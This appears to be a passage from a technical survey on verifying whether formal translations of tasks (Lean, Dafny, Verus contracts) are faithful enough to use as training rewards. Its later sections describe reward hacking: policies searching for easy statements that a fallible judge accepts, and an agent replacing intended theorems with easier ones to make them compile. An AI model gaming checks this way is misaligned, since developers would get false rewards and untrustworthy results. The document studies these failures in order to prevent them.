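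When a translator makes mistakes less often than the judge, most of the judge's rejections are wrong. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 compiling translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and found only four translation errors, though Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. The arithmetic is similar to that for false rewards. Suppose a judge makes the wrong decision on 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. Then 79% of its rejections are justified if 30% of translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are justified if 1% are unfaithful.

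Asking a language model about specific kinds of error finds more errors but raises many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 one category of error at a time, with examples. It detected 91% of the known errors in a set of 92 difficult problems, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Such a judge is useful for choosing which problems people should review.

### Translating back into English

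A model that has just read the task may interpret the formal statement to match it, even when the two differ. To avoid this, the tool in *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has one model describe the formal statement in plain English without seeing the task. A second model then compares that description with the task, without seeing the formal statement.

One Dafny task was to remove the first element of a list, but the contract described removing the last. The first model described the result as containing all elements except the last, and the second model immediately flagged the conflict with the task.

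Amster and colleagues built a test of 3,234 pairs, each with a task and a formal statement, in four formal languages. In some pairs they damaged the task or the formal statement. In others they rewrote the formal statement without changing its meaning, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing an edit. They compared the tool with a single judge that saw both texts and had the same list of harmless rewrites. The tool's average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful pairs was 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the judge's, depending on the language.

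For a reward, the two success rates matter separately. On the Lean statements they moved in opposite directions:

| Method | Faithful pairs accepted | Unfaithful pairs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 70.5% | 4.1% | 0.66 |
| claimcheck | 87.4% | 11.6% | 0.76 |

The tool was more accurate overall but accepted nearly three times as many unfaithful statements. On Dafny contracts, it improved both rates. The benefit shrank with stronger judges and almost disappeared with the strongest one tested. Most of the unfaithful pairs contained simple planted errors, such as a negated claim or a changed number, so real mistranslations could give different results.

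Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, used a round trip to check formalizations. A language model translated 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into formal logic, translated the result back into English, and then formalized that English again. The solver Z3 checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. If they weren't, a model decided which step had gone wrong and repaired it, up to three times. A separate model compared the original English with the back-translation and found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning in the rules that still failed as in the others.

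Z3 gives an exact answer, but it compares only the two formal versions. If the first translation drops an exception, the English version and the second formal version will lack it too, and Z3 will still find that the two formal versions agree. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and treat agreement as evidence of faithfulness, not proof. Repeated repair may also favour versions that are easy to translate consistently over correct ones.

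### Running tests on the statement

Some checks don't rely on a model's reading. Mei and Douglas (2026, *Beyond LLM Judge*) used two of them, along with a direct comparison and a back-translation, when they formalized a reference work on mathematical functions. In one, a program calculates both sides of an equation at sample values. This catches a wrong sign or constant, but it can miss an equation that fails only at a few isolated points.

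The second test looks for empty theorems. A program replaces the conclusion of a proved theorem with a meaningless placeholder and checks the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. Mei and Douglas added this test after a theorem whose hypotheses could not all be true had passed a back-translation check. A developer could run it on every proof before rewarding it.

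Of the statements the combined method accepted from 471 in this project, 4.8% were wrong, compared with 15.7% of those GPT-5.5 accepted as a single judge. The table converts these results, and those for ProofNet, into the error rates used for other scorers.

| Statements | Method | Unfaithful accepted | Faithful rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function reference | GPT-5.5 | 9.7% | 17.6% | 0.73 |
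| Function reference | Combined | 1.7% | 45.1% | 0.53 |
| ProofNet | GPT-5.5 | 12.7% | 8.0% | 0.79 |
| ProofNet | Combined | 6.9% | 14.7% | 0.78 |

J is the wrong measure for choosing tasks before training, even though the single judge scores better on it. Rejecting a faithful statement loses one task, which the developer can usually replace, whereas accepting a trivial one can produce false rewards every time the task comes up. Some rejections of supposedly correct statements were also justified. Experts examined statements that the method had flagged in RLM25, a set of 617 from research projects, and confirmed 205 defects.

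For programs, tests can replace much of the judging. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asks language models to write contracts for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The contracts are for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. The researchers turned each contract into a program they could run and tested it with four kinds of example:

- valid inputs, which the precondition should accept
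- invalid inputs, which it should reject
- right outputs, which the postcondition should accept
- wrong outputs, which it should reject.

Suppose the task is to find the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A contract that only requires the chosen position to contain a 20 would also accept the last 20. A test with that wrong output would expose the mistake. Many of the tests come from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs, and those tests revealed faults that the official tests missed.

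The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote contracts that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. An LLM judge missed 26% of the faulty contracts that the tests caught. Like the tests in SpecRL, these tests can miss a weak contract, and the method works only where someone has collected good examples.

### When the task itself is ambiguous

All of these checks assume that the English has one meaning. An exercise in ProofNet concerns a vector space V but doesn't specify whether its scalars are real or complex numbers. Earlier in the textbook, the author explains that such results cover both. The Lean version covered only complex numbers, and the experts who built the benchmark didn't notice.

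In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when they lack such information. They removed the surrounding text from 146 pairs of English and Lean statements, which left 85 that nobody could decide. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, recognized only 28.2% of these. The models often gave a definite verdict anyway, so a judge's confidence doesn't show that the task is clear.

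Careful authors also write ambiguous problem statements. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. The published wording of problem 728 left out an upper limit, which made the question trivial. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, and Green explained only afterwards that the complex case was the actual challenge.

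When a task has two plausible readings, a developer can formalize both, as *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to do. If one reading has a very short proof, it probably isn't the one the task's author meant. If the task remains unclear, leaving it out of training is safer.

### Has the LLM judge returned?

If a language model decides whether each translation is faithful, the verifier has only partly replaced the judge. But the judge now compares two short statements instead of assessing a long argument, and tests can catch some of its mistakes. The most important factor is whether the policy can influence the text that the judge reads.

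| Arrangement | What the policy controls | How it can exploit the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Statements fixed before training | Only the proof | It can find existing mistranslations but can't create new ones |
| Another model translates outputs during training | The answer or argument to be translated | It can learn which outputs lead to easy statements |
| The policy writes the statement | The statement and the proof | It can search freely for easy statements that the judge accepts |

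If the formal statements are fixed, the judge checks them all before training begins. If it approves 20 trivial statements, that number stays at 20 however long the policy trains. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, notes that checking tools like Comparator need statements fixed in advance anyway.

The developer also has time to check fixed statements for faults. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run the prover AlphaProof on their statements, trying to prove and disprove each one, and most of the results they inspect reveal mistranslations. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model translate 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, their agent had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses the same translations, describes the risk of mistranslation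 as fairly low for such conjectures because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

People can also check statements after the policy has proved them. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this for the nine Erdős problems their agent solved. On hard tasks, where false rewards are most common, experts have few solved statements to read. In the example with a 10% solve rate, they would need to read 145 statements instead of 1,000, and each only once, even if the policy proves it many times.

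When another model translates during training, as in the majority vote with a required proof, the policy gains some influence over the formal statement. If the policy supplies only a number, a wrong number usually makes the statement false. But the type of the answer can change what the question means. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of asking Lean for the value of 1/2 × 2, which is 1 if the answer is a real or rational number. If the answer is a natural number, Lean may interpret the whole equation in natural numbers, where 1/2 rounds down to 0, and accept 0. Fixing the answer's type in advance prevents this.

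An answer can also repeat the question, such as "the smallest number with this property", which can make the formal statement true without solving the problem. To prevent this, the developer can require a plain number. If the model translates a whole argument instead of a short answer, the policy has many more ways to find wordings that produce statements that are easy to prove. No one seems to have tested whether policies learn to do this over a long training run.

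A system that writes its own formal statements can work well when people read them. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), the AI system AxiomProver received a conjecture in ordinary language and wrote both the Lean statement and its proof. *Parity of $k$-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026), which covers another result by the same system, prints the Lean statement and explains it so that readers can compare it with the original. The explanation points out that the statement's division of natural numbers rounds down, as the original formula does.

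In training, nobody reads most of the formal statements, and the policy can make many attempts. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of unfaithful statements at random. It has a 34% chance of accepting at least one in eight such attempts, and a 96% chance in 64. If the judge's errors follow a pattern, the policy can learn to produce that pattern, just as other policies learned to write empty headings.

Even without training, compiler feedback can lead a model to write translations that compile but don't mean what the task meant. Zhang and colleagues let an agent based on GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages and revise its translations. The share that compiled rose by 49.3 percentage points on average, but nearly half of that gain consisted of translations that the judges rejected. The judges accepted 82.9% of the agent's translations when it finished within two steps, but only 11.5% when it took 19 or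 more. The long runs were probably on harder problems, but some repairs also replaced the intended theorem with one that was easier to compile.

A developer who wants the policy to write statements can limit the search by separating writing them from proving them. In Mei and Douglas's project, an agent writes the statements, which are frozen before any agent tries to prove them. If the policy earned one reward for writing a faithful statement and another for proving statements from a trusted source, it would gain nothing from making its own statements easy to prove. It could still learn to write statements that the judge wrongly accepts as faithful.
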